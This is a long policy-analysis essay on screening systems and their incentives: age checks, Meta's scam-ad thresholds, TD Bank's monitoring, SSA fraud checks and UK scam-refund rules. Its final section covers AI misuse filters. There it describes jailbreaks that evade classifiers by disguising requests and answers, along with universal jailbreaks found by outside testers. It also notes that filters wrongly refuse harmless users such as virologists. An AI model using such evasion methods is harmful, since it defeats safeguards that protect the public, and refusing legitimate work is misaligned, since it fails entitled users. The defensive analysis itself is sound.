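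Ofcom did get some services to strengthen their age checks. Around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services in December 2025, even though these services had age checks. After Ofcom contacted them, the services began to add challenge ages and liveness detection. Ofcom also fined AVS, a pornography provider, £1 million. The law firm Slaughter and May concluded from the case that checks must not be easy to circumvent.

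Suppliers defended the technology by blaming poor versions of it. When children described drawing on facial hair to look older, Andy Lulham of the supplier Verifymy said these stories exposed weak checks that would almost certainly fail Ofcom's criteria, according to Biometric Update. He is probably right about the weakest checks. But if every check that a child fools is then judged not to have been "highly effective", no evidence could count against Ofcom's standard.

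Much less is known about adults who fail age checks. On average, services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be adults. The other 42.2% included children and adults who looked young, and there is no way to tell how many were adults. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom figures on successful appeals, and many had no appeal process.

Appeals can also create privacy risks. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier had exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had used the photographs to review age appeals. In February 2026 Discord announced worldwide age checks, then postponed them when users objected.

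The games platform Roblox began requiring a face-based age check for chat in a few countries in late 2025, and worldwide in January 2026. Traders were soon selling accounts that had already passed. No liveness test can prevent this, because the person in front of the camera is real and the buyer takes over afterwards. Only repeated checks would help, but they would mean more inconvenience and more face scans. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in her *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that her office had told Roblox it would test the platform rather than rely on the company's assurances.

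### Estimating age near the limit

Software that estimates age from a face can easily tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Suppose its estimates form a bell curve around the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The table gives illustrative figures for how many people would pass with a limit of 16, and with a challenge age of 20, where anyone estimated to be younger needs further proof.

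| True age | Share estimated at 16 or over | Share estimated at 20 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | 1% |
| 15 | 34% | 2% |
| 17 | 66% | 12% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The challenge age stops nearly all the 15-year-olds, but 88% of 17-year-olds, who are old enough, also need another form of proof. When the limit is 18, adults who are stopped might use a credit card or a driving licence. Many 17-year-olds have neither, so a strict check is harder to design for a limit of 16.

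In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on certain social media for under-16s, which it expects to start in spring 2027. Several large platforms currently infer age from a user's behaviour. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), Ofcom doubts that such systems could enforce a meaningful ban at the point of entry, partly because a child must use the service for a while before the software has anything to analyse.

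### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia was the first country to require social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. The regulator expects platforms to combine several methods of checking age, and does not accept a declared age alone. It does not certify particular methods.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). These are numbers of accounts, and many children had several or had stopped using some, so surveys give a better idea of the effect. The table combines eSafety's survey of parents with the survey of children in its *Early days, early insights* (2026).

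| Measure | Before the rule | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who said their child (8 to 15) had an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children (10 to 15) with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children (10 to 15) who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Parents reported a much larger fall than children did. The surveys covered different ages and months, but some parents may also not have known that their child still used social media. The share who were unaware of recent use rose from 23% to 33%, which suggests that some children had become more discreet.

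Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch videos without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Another study found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media after six months, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*.

Children who still had an account could give several reasons. Half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Another 18.2% said that a check had got their age wrong, 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID, and 7.4% had used a VPN, which hides the user's location. Wrong estimates thus let about 8% of all the children surveyed stay on a platform (0.182 × 0.421), fewer than missing checks did.

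Some platforms also ran the checks badly. At least one invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. This helped people who had mistyped their birthday, but it also gave 14- and 15-year-olds a chance to pass. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although suppliers recommended no more than five. If attempts were independent, a 15-year-old with a 34% chance of passing each one would have an 88% chance of passing within five and would almost always pass within ten. The true figures are lower because a child who looks young on one attempt will tend to look young on the next, but changes in light or angle can still move an estimate across the limit.

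When a parent reported a child's account, some platforms let the child repeat the same face check that had already given the wrong result. eSafety wanted platforms to use a stronger check after a report, such as a bank or ID check. Some platforms limited the number of attempts after eSafety raised the problem, so regulation did lead to partial fixes.

### Why no platform had paid a fine

In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. The regulator told senators in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that it could not simply issue fines. It had to prove that a platform's systems and processes were inadequate, and showing that children still had accounts was not enough. A court would decide what was reasonable.

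The platforms held most of the evidence. *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases* (Maguire, 2026) reports that in July eSafety thought it was unlikely to succeed in court because it could not compel companies to produce key documents. The government had already proposed doubling the maximum penalty and letting the regulator demand documents from platforms and their age-check suppliers, according to *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (AdNews, 2026).

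MLex (2026) reported that by 19 August eSafety was calling enforcement action "likely" but had still not started penalty proceedings. The new powers were in place by October, when communications minister Anika Wells said she expected legal action against all five platforms. By then the maximum penalty was A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026). *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Wells saying the commissioner was using the powers "to prepare her case".

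### Checks bought to obey a rule

A platform gains a user when its age check wrongly accepts a 15-year-old, whereas a bank that accepts a cloned voice may have to refund a customer. In the break-even model, the platform's loss share is zero or even negative, as Michigan's was with MiDAS, so the threat of a penalty has to give it a reason to prevent such errors.

Suppose that a better check would cost a platform A$15 million a year, counting both the check itself and the advertising revenue from the children it removed. The platform saves money by keeping the weak check as long as

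A$15 million > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Under Australia's original maximum penalty of A$49.5 million, the better check would pay for itself only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 30% a year, compared with 14% under a maximum of A$109.2 million. These costs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out reputation and any later restrictions. Still, it suggests that the power to demand documents may matter more than the larger fine, because a regulator that expects to lose in court poses little threat under either maximum.

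Ofcom found that the direct cost of age checks was not prohibitive for British pornography sites, but that many sites lost a lot of visitors, while some sites without checks gained them. One provider dropped digital identity services after a week because users were giving up partway through. Sites therefore have good reason to choose the quickest check that the regulator will accept, and face estimates made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample. Sites have no commercial reason to find out whether a quick check is weak.

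The cases so far make it plausible, but do not establish, that institutions keep a broken check more often when they bought it to obey a rule. HSBC and Lloyds kept voice checks that they had bought to cut costs and fraud, so keeping a broken check is common when the check is voluntary too. Bank checks at account opening are partly compulsory and partly voluntary, because US rules require banks to verify new customers and banks also want to reduce fraud losses. Regulators' reports omit most company names, so outsiders cannot count how many age checks platforms have kept, patched or replaced.

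A check is harder to withdraw when the law requires it. A platform that switches off its face estimates must replace them, break the law or leave the country. As of June 2026, 64 of Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, ten restricted access from Britain and the other 26 still showed pornography without checks. But a legal requirement also gives a regulator the authority to order repairs. eSafety and Ofcom both pressed companies to fix specific faults within months, whereas no British regulator publicly told Lloyds to limit attempts at its voice check.

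### Is an imperfect age check still useful?

Regulators reply that an age check can do a lot of good without stopping every determined teenager. It protects children in proportion to how many it stops, so its average performance matters more than one person getting past it with a video game character. A bank, by contrast, has to worry about the best attacks, because a thief who fools it once may empty an account.

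Ofcom's tracking study found that 7% of 8- to 14-year-olds visited a pornography site with age checks, and that many of those who encountered a check seemed to give up. Some of them may have gone to a site without checks instead, since 47% of the pornography sites that children visited had none. In a separate survey, only 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN to get around age restrictions in the previous six months, though children may under-report this.

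The benefits on social media are less clear. Before the duties took effect, 70% of British 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% afterwards. Age checks are only one influence on this figure, since platforms also have to find harmful content and stop recommending it. Australia's eSafety argues that even small effects can matter across a whole population. It has also credited the rule with encouraging wider changes, such as Google's plan for age checks in its app store.

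A fall of ten percentage points in account ownership within a few months is a real effect, and platforms should not have to defeat every VPN to preserve it. But the existence of determined users does not excuse platforms for not yet having asked half of the remaining account holders for proof of age, or for letting 15-year-olds retry a face check until they passed.

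## 2024 to 2026: fraud screening when blocking costs revenue

A platform gains a paying customer when a fraudster gets past its advertiser screening, and loses a sale when the screening works. A weak age check similarly brings a platform more young users. Managers can respond to this pressure without changing the model, by raising the threshold for a ban or by leaving out whatever would be expensive to check. Britain's refund rules of October 2024 gave banks the opposite incentive.

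### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

Meta uses automated systems to estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal documents that the company banned advertisers only when these systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. His articles on Meta, some co-written, won a Pulitzer Prize and appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

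Advertisers who scored below 95% but still looked like probable fraudsters could keep advertising, but from 2024 they had to pay more than others to win Meta's ad auctions. Staff called this "penalty bids". Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Meta staff estimated in late 2024 that the company earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. They also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the second estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

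Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue after penalty bids began, according to Stone, so the bids were not simply a way to profit from fraud. But Meta earns more from each scam ad that still wins its auction, and the surcharge doesn't help the people who fall for the ad.

### What a 95% threshold implies

The loss-share model can be extended to show when a ban pays for the company. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the company's loss from banning an honest advertiser, *R* its revenue from a fraudster, *L* the victims' losses and *s* the company's loss share. A ban then pays if

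p(sL − R) > (1 − p)H

which gives a threshold of

p = H / (H + sL − R)

A threshold of 95% makes financial sense if banning an honest advertiser costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The table uses illustrative figures in which an honest advertiser is worth $1,000 to the company, and a fraudster spends $500 on ads and takes $5,000 from victims.

| Company's share of victims' losses | Certainty at which a ban pays |
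|---|---|
| 10% or less | never |
| 11% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 18% |

A company that pays almost none of the fraud losses has no direct financial reason to ban anyone, however good its model is. Meta did ban advertisers, so it must have given some weight to its reputation, its users or the risk of penalties.

There is also a reasonable argument for a high threshold, since a false accusation could ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for most of its customers. But if Meta's scores are accurate, 1,000 advertisers who score 90% include about 900 fraudsters and 100 honest businesses. Letting all of them advertise protects the honest businesses but lets the fraudsters keep defrauding people. Meta could instead have suspended such advertisers until they proved their identity, which would have delayed honest businesses but deprived many fraudsters of their anonymity.

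### The limit on lost revenue

In February 2025 a Meta manager told the team vetting questionable advertisers that its work could cost the company no more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered revenue lost by blocking scams and by blocking honest ads by mistake. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

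At the rate staff had estimated, higher-risk scam ads would have brought in $3.5 billion over the same six months. If the limit counted all the revenue from each blocked ad, the team could have removed less than 4% of them. It could have removed more if the limit counted only the net loss, because another advertiser usually buys the space. Either way, blocking legitimate ads by mistake uses up part of the limit and leaves less for blocking scams. A better model would let the team stop more fraud within the limit, but the limit would not rise if fraud suddenly increased.

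Meta's experience in China suggests that stricter enforcement worked. Chinese companies spent $18.4 billion on its ads in 2024, mostly to reach customers abroad, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After what an internal document called a "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), the company asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

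Ads from some Chinese agencies were also protected from automatic removal. If the software flagged one, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. This delay mostly helped fraudsters, although human review would have helped the claimants whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, more than three-quarters of it through protected accounts. A colleague said Meta would not punish the agencies because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million.

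### Identity checks, fines and lawsuits

Meta could have required every advertiser to prove its identity, as Google had been doing gradually since 2020. Staff thought this would reduce scams and that Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would not or could not comply. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach $7.9 billion a year. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although Stone said that verified advertisers already accounted for 70% of revenue.

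Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, so Meta complied. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, but the company's systems showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell 96% over a year, though it had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own software and collecting reports from the public.

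Elsewhere, Meta tried to avoid such rules. Japanese regulators judged the company partly by searching its public library of ads, so staff repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone said this was not misleading, because the ads disappeared from the platforms too. The deleted ads did, but the searches no longer showed how common scams were on the rest of the platform. Meta used the same tactic in other countries.

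The articles had some legal consequences within two months. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the lawsuit. Two senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and the European Commission formally requested information about scam ads. Taiwan had by then fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. That was a trivial sum for Meta, but the threat of much larger fines had already worked.

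### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

A threshold matters only for transactions that reach the screening system. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* states that from January 2018 to April 2024, automated monitoring at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left out 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The bank had intentionally excluded all domestic transfers through the US automated clearing house, which handles payments such as wages and bills, along with most cheques and many other transactions.

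The bank was supposed to be looking for money laundering. The software for this works much like fraud screening, comparing transactions with suspicious patterns and flagging matches for staff to investigate. But fraud victims complain and the bank may have to refund them, whereas launderers are customers whose payments go where they intend, and they have every reason to keep quiet. The bank therefore has almost no losses of its own to prevent, only the risk that the authorities will punish it.

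TD Bank's senior executives held spending down under what they called a "flat cost paradigm". According to *TD Bank's $3 Billion Wake-Up Call*, this prevented annual increases in the monitoring budget, even after repeated warnings from regulators and the bank's own auditors. The bank added no new patterns to its monitoring from 2014 to 2022. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* adds that the bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects and prioritized the "customer experience".

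No improvement to the model could have made up for examining so few transactions. If laundering had been spread evenly across all transactions and the software had caught 90% of it in the 8% it examined, it would have caught only about 7% overall (0.08 × 0.9). Three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. It was the first national bank to admit conspiring to launder money. Settlements with other regulators brought the total to $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal. That is about $320 million for each year of the offence, which ran from January 2014 to October 2023. The bank would have profited from neglect only if it had saved more than this, but its executives could not know in advance that the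 authorities would catch them, so they had reason to discount the penalty.

Besides paying fines, the bank had to accept an independent monitor and a limit on its US assets, which might hurt its value more than the fines, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). The investigations had already forced it to abandon a $13.4 billion purchase of First Horizon, an American bank, according to Fortune (2024). A limit on growth is harder than a fine to treat as a cost of doing business, because the more a bank wants to grow, the more income it gives up.

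### A fraud check that lasted a month

The US Social Security Administration had no revenue to protect when it began screening benefit claims made by phone, but it withdrew the most disruptive part of the check within about five weeks. The policy began with a misunderstanding about base rates. In March 2025 Elon Musk and other supporters of the government's cost-cutting drive said that 40% of calls to the agency, or in some versions 40% of calls to change bank details, came from fraudsters. In the agency's figures, 40% of fraud involving changes to bank details was associated with phone calls. If the agency received a million calls and there were 1,000 such frauds, 400 of them by phone, only 0.04% of the calls would be fraudulent.

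The Social Security Administration first announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone. It then reversed this, and on 14 April it started checking phone claims for "patterns and anomalies" in the person's account, according to PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures*. It held claims for three days while the software ran, and people whose claims looked suspicious had to prove their identity at an office. An employee said the agency used tools from the credit bureau TransUnion and from Pindrop, the company that Amazon recommended to its former voice-check customers.

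GovExec's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports results from an internal document. The software flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and only two had a high probability of fraud. Retirement claims took 25% longer to process. If the agency held all 110,000 claims for the full three days, it imposed 330,000 days of delay, or 165,000 for each probable fraud. The software may have missed some fraud, and the new check may have deterred some, but neither possibility justifies delaying everyone's claims.

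The agency dropped the three-day hold in mid-May and said it would refine the software to flag only the most suspicious claims. It kept separate restrictions on changing bank details by phone, which required a one-time code from the caller's online account. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that these tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in four weeks. The agency claimed savings of $19.9 million. It said up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again and considered this strong evidence of fraud, but it could equally mean that many honest people gave up. California faced the same ambiguity when claimants did not open its emails.

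In July, GovExec (2025) linked the reversal to the press reports, but the agency's own staff had already been examining whether to drop the check. They had good reason to drop it, since it was slowing their work when more than 140,000 retirement claims had been waiting for over 60 days, and they could remove the hold without buying a replacement. Michigan, which collected penalties from the people MiDAS accused, took 22 months to switch off its automatic findings.

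### Britain makes banks pay for transfer scams

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks a bank's customer into transferring money. A bank that stops a suspicious payment annoys the customer who wants to make it, and until October 2024 a British bank that let the payment through could often leave the customer with the loss.

Many large banks had joined a voluntary code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at firms outside it. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Under the rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, the victim's bank must normally refund an eligible claim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who were not careful enough, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder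 for them to protect themselves. The rules do not cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

The new loss share gives receiving banks a reason to act on much weaker suspicions. The average case in 2025 cost about £2,300, so a receiving bank's half is about £1,150. If checking an incoming payment costs the bank £50 in staff time and annoyance, and the bank earns no revenue from the fraudster, the threshold formula gives 50 ÷ (50 + 1,150), or about 4%. But about 96% of payments scoring just above that threshold are honest, so the rule also gives banks a reason to question many honest customers.

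### What the rule did to banks' screening

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the main rules, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) collected data from 23 payment firms and found that they had strengthened their screening considerably since 2023. Firms most often reported better monitoring of transactions and customers, and many bought tools from outside suppliers. Some replaced simple limits on payment size with models that accounted for the type of scam and the customer's risk.

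The change was greatest where firms' share of the losses rose most, at firms outside the old code and in the screening of incoming money. At one firm outside the code, the chief executive led a review that produced new machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments. The firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment". Members of the code had already been paying for many of their customers' losses, and mostly said the rule sped up changes they had planned.

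Fraud also fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the incentive explanation but does not prove it. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next, and some of these had immature controls that they would probably have improved without the rule. The interviews are more persuasive because several firms said they had based spending decisions on expected refunds.

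Frontier found more friction under the new controls, mostly for risky payments such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and little sign of wider harm. It did not measure how many legitimate payments the controls stopped, and without that figure nobody can say how much of the extra security came from better models and how much from lower thresholds for stopping a payment.

### What happened to total losses

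Frontier estimated that losses to transfer scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were 21% lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. But UK Finance reported that losses to all transfer scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

| Measure | 2023 | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent by Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
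| Losses to scams with payments abroad, personal accounts | £21m | £60m (2025) |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, personal accounts | £59m | £153m (2025) |
| All transfer scam losses | £459.7m | £576.4m (2025) |

The discrepancy is mainly due to timing. Frontier counted scams by when the victim paid, and included only those reported within six months so that periods were comparable. UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the case. Victims of investment scams can take an average of 18 months to report them, so many cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Investment scam losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, accounting for about £63 million of the £92 million increase in total losses.

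UK Finance said that delayed reports alone could not account for the rapid rise in purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive. Losses to these scams rose by 20% to a record £118.1 million, and buyers usually notice them quickly. Losses to criminals posing as banks or the police fell. Banks can catch some of these impersonation scams by checking whether the account name matches the intended recipient, but that does not help when the customer has chosen to pay a fake seller.

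Transfer scam losses kept rising in 2026, reaching £316 million in the first half of the year, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Old cases may still explain part of the increase, since a scam reported in that period 18 months after it began would date from July to December 2024, but this explanation weakens with every quarter.

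Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad nearly tripled. Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges grew too, though they had been growing before the rule and many are already counted in Frontier's main figures.

Frontier put firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The benefit rises by £18 million if scams with longer reporting delays fell at the same rate. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million increase in scams abroad, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thought the overall effect was probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule. This is plausible, but the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to test it. The Payment Systems Regulator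 announced that the £73 million fall was "due to the policy", although Frontier, its consultant, had concluded only that the rule was a key driver.

The rule's effect on refunds is clearer, but the best-known figure exaggerates it. The refund rate was 88% both in the first year and over the 18 months to March 2026, in which banks repaid £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That rate leaves out claims that banks rejected as ineligible, and 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. Frontier's broader measure of refunds rose from 54% of losses before the rule to 65% afterwards. There was little sign that guaranteed refunds made customers careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and in a January 2025 survey 24% of consumers knew the rule existed.

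Refunds still leave criminals with most of the money, since victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. The rule also leaves out the companies through which criminals find their victims. UK Finance reports that 66% of transfer scam cases in 2025 began online and another 17% began by phone or text message. The online cases accounted for 32% of losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, which would benefit its own members. Meta's own analysts estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, more than nine times the fines it expected.

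## 2023 to 2026: misuse filters on AI models and what developers do when they fail

An AI developer that blocks a suspicious request risks annoying an honest user, just as a bank does when it questions a payment. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Users keep finding jailbreaks, or ways around this training, so several developers have added misuse filters. These are separate classifiers that check the user's request and the model's answer and block whatever looks dangerous.

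### How a misuse filter works

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a list of written rules that separates allowed from forbidden content. Engineers train a fairly small language model on artificial examples based on these rules. The model then scores each real conversation, and the system blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold.

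Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds so that the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, and then measured how many attacks got through. Identity checks involve the same trade-off between refusing legitimate users and letting attackers through, but NIST's identity standard starts from the share of impostors accepted.

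Computing demands also matter much more for misuse filters than for identity checks. A bank may compare a caller's voice once per call, but a misuse filter has to read everything the model writes as the model writes it.

The first version of Anthropic's filter used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers got past it by disguising their requests and the model's answers so that neither looked dangerous on its own. Anthropic's engineers replaced both with one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This worked better but increased the filter's computation by 50%, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

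The biggest saving came from a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's own internal calculations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model produces a long list of numbers, *ψ*. The probe multiplies these by learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

z = w · ψ + b

A high *z* suggests harmful content. During training, the engineers averaged *z* over 16 tokens in a row so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to calculate *ψ* anyway.

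When the probe's score passes a low threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, which cleared about 99% of it, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe's threshold has to be low because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

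The errors of the probe and the classifier were also more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the two together stopped more recorded attacks than either did alone. Lloyds's two checks, a date of birth and a voice match, lacked this independence.

### What the published figures show

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that its filter refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In Anthropic's automated test, an early version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

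Automated tests are useful for comparing filters, but, as with a voice check's false match rate, the attacks don't adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also paid people to try to get past their filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a serious flaw whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

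| Filter | Computing cost (earlier filter = 100) | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter, two separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

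The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The newest filter adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the earlier filter added about as much as the one from 2025. Developers can hardly cite computing costs as a reason to leave such a filter out.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, but their own version of the earlier filter refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The older figure also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 extra refusals. It counts conversations, while the newer figure counts queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

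The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. If the newest filter were no better than the two-stage one, testers would have found about four serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Its apparent advantage could therefore easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. No paid tester found an attack on the two-stage filter that got answers in nearly full detail to every question. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

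Filters can also do some good when they fail, because an attacker may have to confuse the model to get past them. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and it normally answered 74.2% of them correctly. Under two types of attack that disguise the conversation, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, and somebody may find one that reduces it even less.

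### Who gets refused

A filter that refuses only 0.05% of queries can still refuse mostly harmless ones, because dangerous queries are rare, as fraud is among benefit claims. Suppose users send 10 million queries, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter refuses 5,000 queries. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous ones, the other 4,900 refusals, or 98%, go to people who meant no harm.

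A wrongly refused user usually loses much less than a wrongly accused benefit claimant, and can often rephrase the question. But some users are wrongly refused more often than others. A filter for biological weapons will often stop a virologist but hardly ever someone looking for a cooking recipe.

Developers can accept more false alarms from a system that only alerts staff. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes such a system, in which Anthropic's model Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it has answered. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious. If 100 out of a million conversations were serious cases, it would flag 94 of them and about 10,000 others. That is too many false alarms to block every flagged conversation,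 but each flag comes with a priority score and a one-sentence explanation, so reviewers can start with the worst.

The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so the 78% measures agreement between two systems rather than the share of real misuse caught. Since June 2026, the new layer has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's older methods had missed, which is better evidence of its value than the 78%.

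### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every one. The answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), covers models released up to October 2025.

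The effort required had grown, however. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to beat the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. This is an improvement, but the comparison covers only one pair of systems, in the area of misuse that developers defend best. Seven hours is also only a working day for an expert, though the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

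Progress elsewhere was uneven. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be well protected against biological misuse but poorly protected against other kinds. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Across the models in a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Users can switch off the filter on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

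Later tests found the same unevenness. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Attackers can choose which model to use, so one company's very good filter protects the public only to the extent that rival models are less useful to them or also well defended.

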